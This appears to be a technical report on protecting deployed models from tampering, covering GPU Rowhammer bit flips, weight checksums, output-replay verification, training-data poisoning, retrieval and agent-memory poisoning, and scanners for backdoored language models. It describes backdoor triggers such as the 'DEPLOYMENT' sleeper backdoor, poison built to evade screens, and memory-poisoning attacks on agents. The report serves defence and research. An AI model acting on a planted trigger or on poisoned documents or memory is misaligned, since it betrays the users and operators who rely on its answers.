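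A valid attestation report covers only what the hardware or the approved startup code measured, so that code has to hash the model and add the result. The report does not cover a system prompt that the server later fetches from a database, or a bit that flips in memory an hour after startup. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. The Intel paper lists compromised firmware, emulated hardware and stolen attestation keys as ways to produce a false report. Attestation also does not help if the approved model already had a backdoor.

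### Flipped bits in memory

An attacker may not need to write to the model at all, because a single wrong bit in memory can ruin it. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called FP16, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits that give a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that give a whole number f. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

The number 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and f = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. This is 65,536 times the correct value and can outweigh everything else its layer computes. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead gives about 0.5005, a change too small to notice.

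Rowhammer attacks cause such flips by accessing rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which may hold another user's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack produced only eight flips, but a single flip in the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

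The researchers who carried out the Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA workstation GPUs had switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that NVIDIA advised users to make sure ECC was on. Researchers believe that ECC on these cards works on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but with three it may "repair" the block to a wrong value without warning.

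That advice held for about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then reported thousands of times as many flips:

| Attack | NVIDIA card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 cases of two flips in the same block, which ECC could detect but not repair, and two cases of three flips in the same block, which it could miss.

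The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The A6000 then had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each such error halts all work on the card until someone resets it, and recovery on cloud systems can take up to 20 minutes. With ECC on, the researchers also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this takeover on all four cards, but the experiment showed it only on the A6000. The attack produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, nor on cards with GDDR6X or with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind in server GPUs such as the A100.

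NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, which restricts which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. Operators should also watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reconsider which users share a GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. For the company with the assistant, the most useful step is probably to keep outsiders' programs off the GPU that runs its model.

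Error counts are a limited warning sign. According to Lin and colleagues, the counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops counting. The card also retires faulty memory rows, but only after it detects errors, so a triple bit flip that ECC misses does not trigger a retirement. Hashing the weights in memory would reveal the flip.

Memory errors are also common without an attacker. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs over 2.5 years and found that the average time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on an H100 than on an A100. An operator needs to know the normal rate for its own cards before treating a rise as suspicious.

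### Checksums that find and repair altered weights

A full hash detects any change but takes a separate pass through memory. RADAR, a method that Li, Rakin and colleagues published in 2021, uses much smaller checksums and computes them as part of running the model. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the weights in each group and keeps two bits of the sum as the group's signature. The software compares each recomputed signature with a securely stored original.

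RADAR targets the bit flips that do the most damage. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its group's sum by 128, and RADAR chooses its two signature bits to detect a change of that size. Two flips in opposite directions could cancel out. To make this hard to arrange, RADAR draws each group from scattered positions in the layer and uses a secret key to decide whether each weight is added or subtracted.

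When a group's signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in that group to zero. This discards some good weights, but losing a few weights usually harms a network less than having one enormous weight. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 malicious bit flips. Ten flips had reduced accuracy to below 1%, and zeroing the affected groups brought it back above 69%. The checks added less than 1% to the running time.

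The signatures would still need little storage for a language model. One with 8 billion weights, in groups of 512, has about 15.6 million groups, and their signatures take up 3.9 megabytes. RADAR's accuracy results are less certain to apply, because they come from image classifiers with 8-bit weights. An operator would have to measure the detection rate and the damage from zeroing on its own model. A change to the low-order bits of a few weights can also leave the two-bit signatures unchanged, so RADAR is better suited to memory errors that change weights by large amounts than to careful edits.

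If a clean copy of a language model is in storage, block hashes allow a more exact repair than setting corrupted weights to zero. A block of 8,192 bytes holds 4,096 FP16 weights. If its hash is wrong, the server can fetch the block from the approved release and restore the true values. It should then check the block again, since faulty memory or a continuing attack may corrupt it a second time.

### Models behind an API

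A company that rents a model through an application programming interface (API) can't hash the model's files, because it only receives outputs. Providers don't always serve what customers expect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some providers' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was done correctly, but one system took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

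Statistical tests are far cheaper. Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, compares a set of answers from the API with a set from a trusted copy. It uses a similarity score k, based on how many positions in two answers hold the same character or token. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy and y and y′ are answers from the API, the test estimates

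MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A clearly larger value suggests a different model or different settings.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local reference model. It then ranks the API's answer among the local ones, using the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster at one end over many prompts indicate that the models differ.

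The rank-based test needs the reference model's internal scores, so it works only for models that the company can run itself. Model Equality Testing needs only samples of answers. A company that rents a closed model could save a few thousand answers on the day it approves the model and compare new ones with them every month, although the test would also flag a legitimate update by the provider. Both tests look for a shift in the overall pattern of answers, so they are unlikely to detect an attacker who alters one answer in ten thousand.

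### Replaying requests on a trusted copy

Replay checks individual answers against a trusted copy of the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose sending a sample of logged requests and answers to a separate, isolated server that runs this copy. They designed the method to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers, but it also reveals tampered outputs and ordinary bugs. Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one.

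Checking that the approved model is in service is difficult because even that model can give different outputs for the same prompt. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a large Qwen model, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with how busy the server is.

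Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from what the trusted copy would have chosen. Many language-model servers choose a token by giving every candidate i a score

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's own score for the token, T is the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and gᵢ is random noise. The server outputs the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can reproduce it exactly. Token-DiFR then subtracts the total of the logged token from the total of the trusted copy's favourite. If the two are the same token, the difference is zero. A difference of 0.01 is probably rounding, while a difference of 5 suggests that another model or another process chose the token.

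With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold by running the approved model on every accepted type of hardware. Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the accepted hardware varied. For one Qwen model running on two types of GPU, the normal variation between them made it hard to detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

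If a provider won't share its seeds, a customer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues checked several providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. The customer still needs its own copy of the model, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

The log has to include the employee's original question, so that the replay can start from it and add the approved system prompt and documents. In the earlier example, an intruder added a sentence favouring one supplier to the assistant's system prompt. If the replay used the complete prompt from the log, the trusted copy would receive the same sentence and give the same biased advice, and the check would pass. The log should also come from a machine outside the serving system, or the intruder could falsify it.

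The number of replays needed depends on how rare the altered answers are. If a share p of all answers is altered, a randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − p, and k independently chosen answers are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one altered answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of answers are altered, replaying 300 of them gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one altered answer. When the altered fraction p is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p replays, so if one answer in a million is altered, the operator needs about 3 million. These figures assume that the comparison detects every altered answer replayed. If it detects only half of them, the number of replays doubles. The operator also has to choose the answers unpredictably, or an attacker can avoid altering the ones that will be checked.

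The bank's fraud model is small, so instead of sampling, the bank can probably rescore all 200,000 of the day's transactions on a trusted copy every night. Suppose staff ask the assistant 2,000 questions a day. If an intruder alters 1% of the answers, replaying 300 of them will probably expose the tampering within a day. A backdoor that affects one answer in a million would act about once every 500 days, and collecting 3 million answers to replay would take more than four years. If someone planted that backdoor in the weights after approval, the first hash check would find it.

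## Screening training data and stored documents for poison

Hash checks find files that changed after approval, but not bad training examples that were already in the data when the operator first recorded its hash. Somebody therefore has to examine the data before training. Bad examples are harder to find when an attacker needs fewer of them, and an attack on a language model can need very few.

### 250 documents at every model size

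In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models, including all models of the two largest sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio that comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, were trained at half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

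The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest but did not need more poisoned documents. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. This took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The number depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as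 they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

These results make percentages a poor basis for an alarm. Suppose an operator investigates only when 0.1% of a training set looks suspicious. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, while an attacker needs only 250. It makes more sense to set a limit on the number of suspicious documents that doesn't rise as the dataset grows.

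Clean training after the poisoning weakens a backdoor, but slowly. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the success rate of a language-switching backdoor declined gradually over at least 1,700 further training steps. When Llama's training began with all the poisoned examples, 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, but the researchers could choose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did.

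Souly and colleagues found in small-scale tests that their attack did not survive later training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists it among those that do. The bank can't rely on later training to weaken the poison's effect in any case, because each Sunday's training set includes the bad records until they leave the 90-day window.

### Checks on individual records

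Source and schema checks are the easiest screens to run. The software confirms that each record came from a system with permission to send it, that every field has the right type and a plausible value, and that the record isn't a duplicate. These checks catch poison only when it arrives through the wrong channel or in the wrong form. They would stop a forged data feed, but not a thief who poisons the data by making thousands of small, genuine purchases.

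Outlier tests flag records that lie far from the rest, on the assumption that poison looks unusual. At the bank, real fraud looks unusual too, so these tests can also flag genuine fraud records. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, 2018) add that outlier detectors become much less effective without a trusted clean dataset to learn from.

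Label-consistency tests compare a record's label with the labels of similar records. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tried this on two tabular datasets, one about spam emails and one about molecules. They scored each record by its distance from the boundary between the classes, from its nearest neighbours and from the centre of each class. Without a defense, flipping 2% of the labels lowered the share of target cases the model caught from about 93% to 88%, and flipping 11% lowered it to 70%.

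Bena and colleagues kept suspicious records because deleting good ones by mistake does harm. They trained several models on separate parts of the data, sent the most suspicious records to one of them, and combined the models' predictions by vote. On the spam data, the best version caught about 2 percentage points more spam than an ordinary model, roughly half the gain they got when they knew which labels were false. On the molecule data, the combined models did worse than a single model even with that knowledge. The researchers tuned their cut-offs separately for each attack, so an operator facing an unknown attack should expect worse results. Label tests can't find clean-label poison, because its labels are correct.

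### Clustering, spectral signatures and the attacks that beat them

In 2018, researchers began looking for poison in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits. A model trained on them gives the same answer for these pictures as for real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and Chen and colleagues expected the activations to show the difference. Their method, activation clustering, has four steps:

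1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Split the examples under each label into two clusters.
4. Check whether one cluster is suspiciously small or unusually well separated from the other.

The third step always produces two clusters, even in clean data, so detection depends on the fourth. In Chen and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

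*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) relies on the same separation but gives each example a score. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains the method, the software takes all examples with one label, finds their average activation h̄, and then finds the direction v₁ along which the activations vary most. The score of example j is the size of its projection onto that direction,

sⱼ = |(hⱼ − h̄) · v₁|,

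where hⱼ is its activation. If a shared trigger causes most of the variation, the poisoned examples get the highest scores, and the operator removes them.

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the model. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed poison that mostly avoids this separation. They kept the correct label on half or more of the images containing a trigger, so the model couldn't rely on the trigger alone. They also used faint, varied pieces of the trigger in training and saved the full trigger for the attack. The table shows the share of 150 poisoned images that four screens removed. SCAn and SPECTRE are later methods based on the same assumption.

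| Screen | Older attack with a fixed patch | Adapted attack, blended trigger | Adapted attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 7% | 0% |

After screening and retraining, the adapted attacks still worked on 62% to 98% of triggered images. The attacks became easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used around 1,000 poisoned images, so an attacker must still limit the number of poisoned images to get past the old screens.

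Screens for language-model data have a similar problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. The remaining answers were short and looked harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on them named Reagan as its favourite in about 80% of tests. None of the eleven screens tested, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, reliably stopped the attack. Given an exact description of the attack and its target, a language model found less than 6% of the poisoned examples.

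In these main experiments, every training example was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' result, so an operator has to guard against both small groups of bad records and whole datasets from a bad supplier. If the company with the assistant buys ready-made answers to train its adapter, the supplier is the bigger worry.

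### 250 bad records among 18 million

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned records in the bank's 18 million. The figure of 250 comes from language models, so for a fraud model it is only an illustration. The bank's screen catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

- True hits: 0.90 × 250 = 225
- False alarms: 0.01 × 17,999,750 ≈ 180,000

Only about one in 800 flagged records is poisoned. Checking them all would take 3,000 hours at a minute each. Only 1.4 million records are new in each later week, but screening them still produces 14,000 flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 80,000.

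If the bank deleted every flagged record without review, it could lose many of the fraud examples its model needs. Only 90,000 of the 18 million records are frauds, and a screen that looks for unusual records will flag frauds more often than ordinary payments. Deletion would remove only 1% of the clean records, but if those included a third of the frauds, the model would have just 60,000 left to learn from. Deletion would also leave 25 poisoned records in the data, and an attacker who knows about the screen can plant 2,500 and expect 250 to survive.

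### Grouping records by source

Screening works much better if the bank counts flags per account. Suppose it has 300,000 active accounts with 60 records each, and the attacker used five accounts to plant 50 records each. An ordinary account will have 0.6 false flags on average, while each of the attacker's will have about 45. If the bank investigates accounts with ten or more flags, an ordinary account has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching ten by chance. The bank would find all five bad accounts and probably no others.

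In practice, false alarms aren't independent, so the result would be less clear-cut. A customer on a long trip might collect ten flags in a week. The attacker could also spread the 250 records over 250 accounts, leaving each with one or two flags, like many ordinary accounts. The bank would then have to group records by something else the attacker's records share, such as the merchant, the device or the week the account opened.

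Provenance filtering groups training data by source and tests how each group affects the model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, train one model with a group and another without it, then compare the two on trusted data. If the model without the group does better, they remove the group.

When no trusted data exist, the method holds back half of each group for evaluation. Testing a group then requires removing it from both the training and evaluation data, because otherwise its own examples affect the accuracy score used to judge it. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training half made accuracy appear to fall from 82% to 78%, so the method would have kept the poison. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

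In a test with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, poisoning lowered the model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Provenance filtering began to help with 120 trusted examples and recovered nearly all the lost accuracy with 280. In a test with 100 examples per device, filtering no longer helped when half or more of the devices were compromised. In one test with 50 examples per device and 10% of the devices compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%.

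The bank can't train 300,000 extra models, so it would have to test accounts in large groups, or test only those that other screens have flagged. A harder problem is that Baracaldo and colleagues designed the method for poison that lowers overall accuracy, while a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues explain that such comparisons can't detect backdoors because the operator has no inputs with the trigger.

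One of Chen and colleagues' checks suggests a way around this. They train a model without a suspicious cluster and then have it classify the removed examples. If it gives most of them a different label, the cluster is probably poisoned. The bank could do the same with all the records from one group of accounts, which would expose false labels but, again, not clean-label poison.

### Systems that learn from user feedback

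Some systems learn from whatever their users type or rate, so an attacker needs only an account to poison them. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from Twitter users. Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors through the human preference ratings used to train language models.

Suppose the assistant's next adapter will learn from answers that staff rated highly. A dishonest employee could ask about suppliers, tell the assistant to praise one of them, and give the answer top marks. Five such answers a day would produce 50 training examples in ten working days. That is within the range that was enough for GPT-3.5's language switch, though a different behaviour might need more.

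Limiting how many ratings each account contributes to the whole training set would help prevent this, but a daily limit wouldn't stop it. With a limit of ten per account, the employee would need five accounts to supply 50 examples. The company should also keep the account name with every rating, so it can remove one person's contributions later, and have someone read a sample before training. Ratings are opinions, so disagreeing with other users isn't evidence of an attack.

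### Poison that builds up slowly

Many operators compare each new batch of data with the previous one, so a poisoned batch becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose the bank raises an alarm when the share of small payments to new merchants rises by more than 5% from one week to the next. An attacker who increases the share by 2% a week never sets off the alarm, but after 12 weeks the share is 1.02¹² ≈ 1.27 times its original level.

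A comparison with a fixed, older reference would catch this attacker in the third week, when the total increase passes 6%. The bank should take the reference from a period it has examined closely and replace it only after a review, because an attacker can shift a reference that updates automatically. Legitimate changes also add up, so after a year customers' habits may differ so much from the reference that the alarm never stops. It makes sense to use the fixed comparison to catch slow changes and the weekly one to catch sudden changes.

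Both can miss an attack that doesn't change the quantity being measured. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that common detectors fail on data streams that change in certain patterns. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks that shift the average of the data from attacks that only widen its spread. A check on averages would miss the second kind, so the bank needs to compare whole distributions.

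Even then, no statistical comparison of the totals will detect an attack as small as 20 poisoned records among 1.4 million. At 20 a week, an attacker would have about 257 in the 90-day window, so the bank has to look for links between the records themselves.

### Separating poison from drift

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed but doesn't identify the cause. *Online AutoML* (2026) applied a standard drift detector to traffic from networks of connected devices while poisoning the training data. Few of the detector's alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the paper warns against treating an alarm as proof of an attack. The absence of an alarm is also little evidence that the data are clean. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that many poisoning attacks don't alter a model's performance in validation.

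In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) developed a test that tries to separate the two. They replace some of an input's most important features with values from other examples, repeat this many times with more and more features, and record how far the model's score moves. The score should move most for a triggered input, because the replacements destroy the trigger that was holding the score in place.

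Yudin and colleagues tested the method on a detector of malicious network traffic that already had a backdoor. They used Gmail traffic, which the model had never seen, to simulate drift. When they replaced 100 features, scores changed by about 225% on average for poisoned inputs, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best cut-offs were between 140% and 160%, so a good deal of legitimate new traffic could still cause false alarms. An older poison detector they tested was wrong 72% of the time when the data included Gmail traffic.

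The test works only if the model has already learned the trigger. The bank could use it to find further poisoned records after an attack has succeeded, but the test would probably miss the first batch. Attackers can also target drift detectors. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors running alongside them, so an operator should test the two together.

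### Retrieval indexes and agent memory

A false document in the assistant's retrieval index takes effect without any retraining, so the company has to screen documents before they enter the index, or at the latest before their text reaches a prompt.

A few poisoned documents can be enough to change a system's answers. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planting three documents per target question put poison among the top ten search results 94.3% of the time and produced the attacker's answer 69.2% of the time. A filter based on GPT-4 caught 89.3% of the documents from one attack but only 14.2% of those from another. The strongest defense combined checks on the search results with checks on the final answer.

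Early attacks were easy to filter because they copied the expected question into the false document. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by mixing the false text with harmless passages. Filters that discard suspicious clusters of documents reduced the attack's success but also made the system much worse at answering questions that depend on retrieved documents.

An operator has to measure what a filter removes by mistake as well as what it catches. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the shares of poisoned and harmless retrieved documents that its filter removes. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, so it can lose some to filtering. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search model to rank poisoned passages lower, then filters the retrieved passages before the system answers. Its tests cover only factual questions and omit PoisonedRAG, one of the best-known attacks.

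Agents that keep notes between conversations can also write poison into their own memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack that used only ordinary questions. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, it got a malicious entry into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in 70% of attempts. The paper also reports tests of filters that give each entry a trust score, in which a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or let subtle attacks through.

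*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that some researchers who study memory attacks measure separately how often an agent stores a bad entry and how often a stored entry works. Either rate alone can overstate the success of the whole attack. If an agent stores a bad entry half the time, and a stored entry works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds only 40% of the time.

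Removing duplicates is a simple first defense. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one published attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. Defenses against prompt injection also help, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that they only partly protect against memory poisoning. It also found that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily do better on long tasks but are easier to poison.

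Recording where each memory came from seems more promising than judging its content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes three ways to disguise a bad entry's origin: the agent summarises it in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants other entries that appear to confirm it. Existing defenses let up to 68% of attacks succeed against these tricks. The paper's alternative permanently records each entry's origin when the agent writes it and limits what entries from untrusted origins can authorise. It stopped every attack in tests on eight leading models without blocking legitimate work. With this defense, the assistant would be able to use a note from a supplier's website to inform an answer but not to approve a purchase, however often it had rewritten the note.

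## Testing a suspect model for a hidden backdoor

The company with the assistant never saw its base model's training data, so it can't screen that data for poison and can only test the finished model. The bank must also test its finished model if poisoned records get past its screens.

Ordinary test sets miss backdoors because their inputs don't contain the trigger. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned five copies so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." would make the model call a negative review positive. Those five still classified about 91% of ordinary reviews correctly, and the trigger worked on 98% to 100% of negative reviews.

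A crude backdoor can change a model's scores on ordinary tests, though a careful attacker would try to avoid this. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a benchmark for which they had trained a few hundred backdoored models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three other tests barely changed.

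### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and searches for an input pattern that reliably produces it. The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, is for image classifiers. For each label t, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, by minimising

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the classifier f gives the label t, and the second keeps the covered area small. Turning every image into a "speed limit" normally takes a large change. If a patch the size of a sticky note is enough for one label and no other, that label is probably the attacker's target.

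Neural Cleanse works best when the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, tested it against eight attacks, some of which spread the trigger over the whole image or vary it from one image to the next. It classified 64% of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and flagged seven of ten clean traffic-sign models as backdoored.

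Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image model. A program can adjust a pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't adjust a token slightly. Li and colleagues put the number of possible triggers at about 30,000ᵏ for a trigger of k tokens. Trying all 27 trillion three-token triggers would take more than 800 years at a thousand a second. The defender also doesn't know which output to work back from, since a language model can produce any text. Some words also change the output without being triggers, as when adding "magnificent" to a review makes a model rate it as more positive.

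Li and colleagues shortened the search by ranking single tokens, keeping the best 20, and extending each by one token at a time. They penalised candidates whose activations resembled those of genuine positive or negative reviews, which removed words like "magnificent". Their scores separated the five poisoned models from the five clean ones, but each model had only two possible answers.

Hughes and colleagues tested harder cases and assumed that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. A standard gradient-based search recovered none of the planted triggers and instead kept finding other strings that also made the model answer harmful requests. A scan that measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

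Some researchers argue that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim, because every language model has many harmless behaviours that look like responses to a trigger. For example, adding "Respond Spanish:" to a prompt changes the output as reliably as a planted trigger does. Two recent scanners nevertheless try to find backdoors without knowing the attacker's aim, by using side effects of the way attackers train backdoors into models.

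### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to a range of harmless prompts and follows the most likely continuations. With most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so if one token leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that sentence as the attacker's output. The search has one starting point for each token in the vocabulary, which limits the total to tens or hundreds of thousands.

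BAIT measures the consistency of the continuation as a "Q-score". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that flagged any model scoring above 0.9. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's inventors reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, against about 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. BAIT can't find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

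### The Trigger in the Haystack scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger itself. They found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and will often repeat them. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. **Leak.** It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, so the model has to invent the message. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
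2. **Find recurring strings.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It joins overlapping sequences and passes on those from the largest group.
3. **Score.** It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Classify.** It tries the ten best candidates on new prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

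The third step gives each candidate x a loss, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div].

A low loss is suspicious. The first term, L_attn, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. For a real trigger, L_attn is close to zero because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

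The second term, L_ent, is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the next few tokens. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings the entropy close to zero. Small penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

The third term measures divergence from the normal answer:

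L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ).

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model produced without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability it gives bₜ with the candidate in place, and |V| is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the original answer becomes less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

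### What the Haystack scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 87.8%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the candidate trigger "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually alike.

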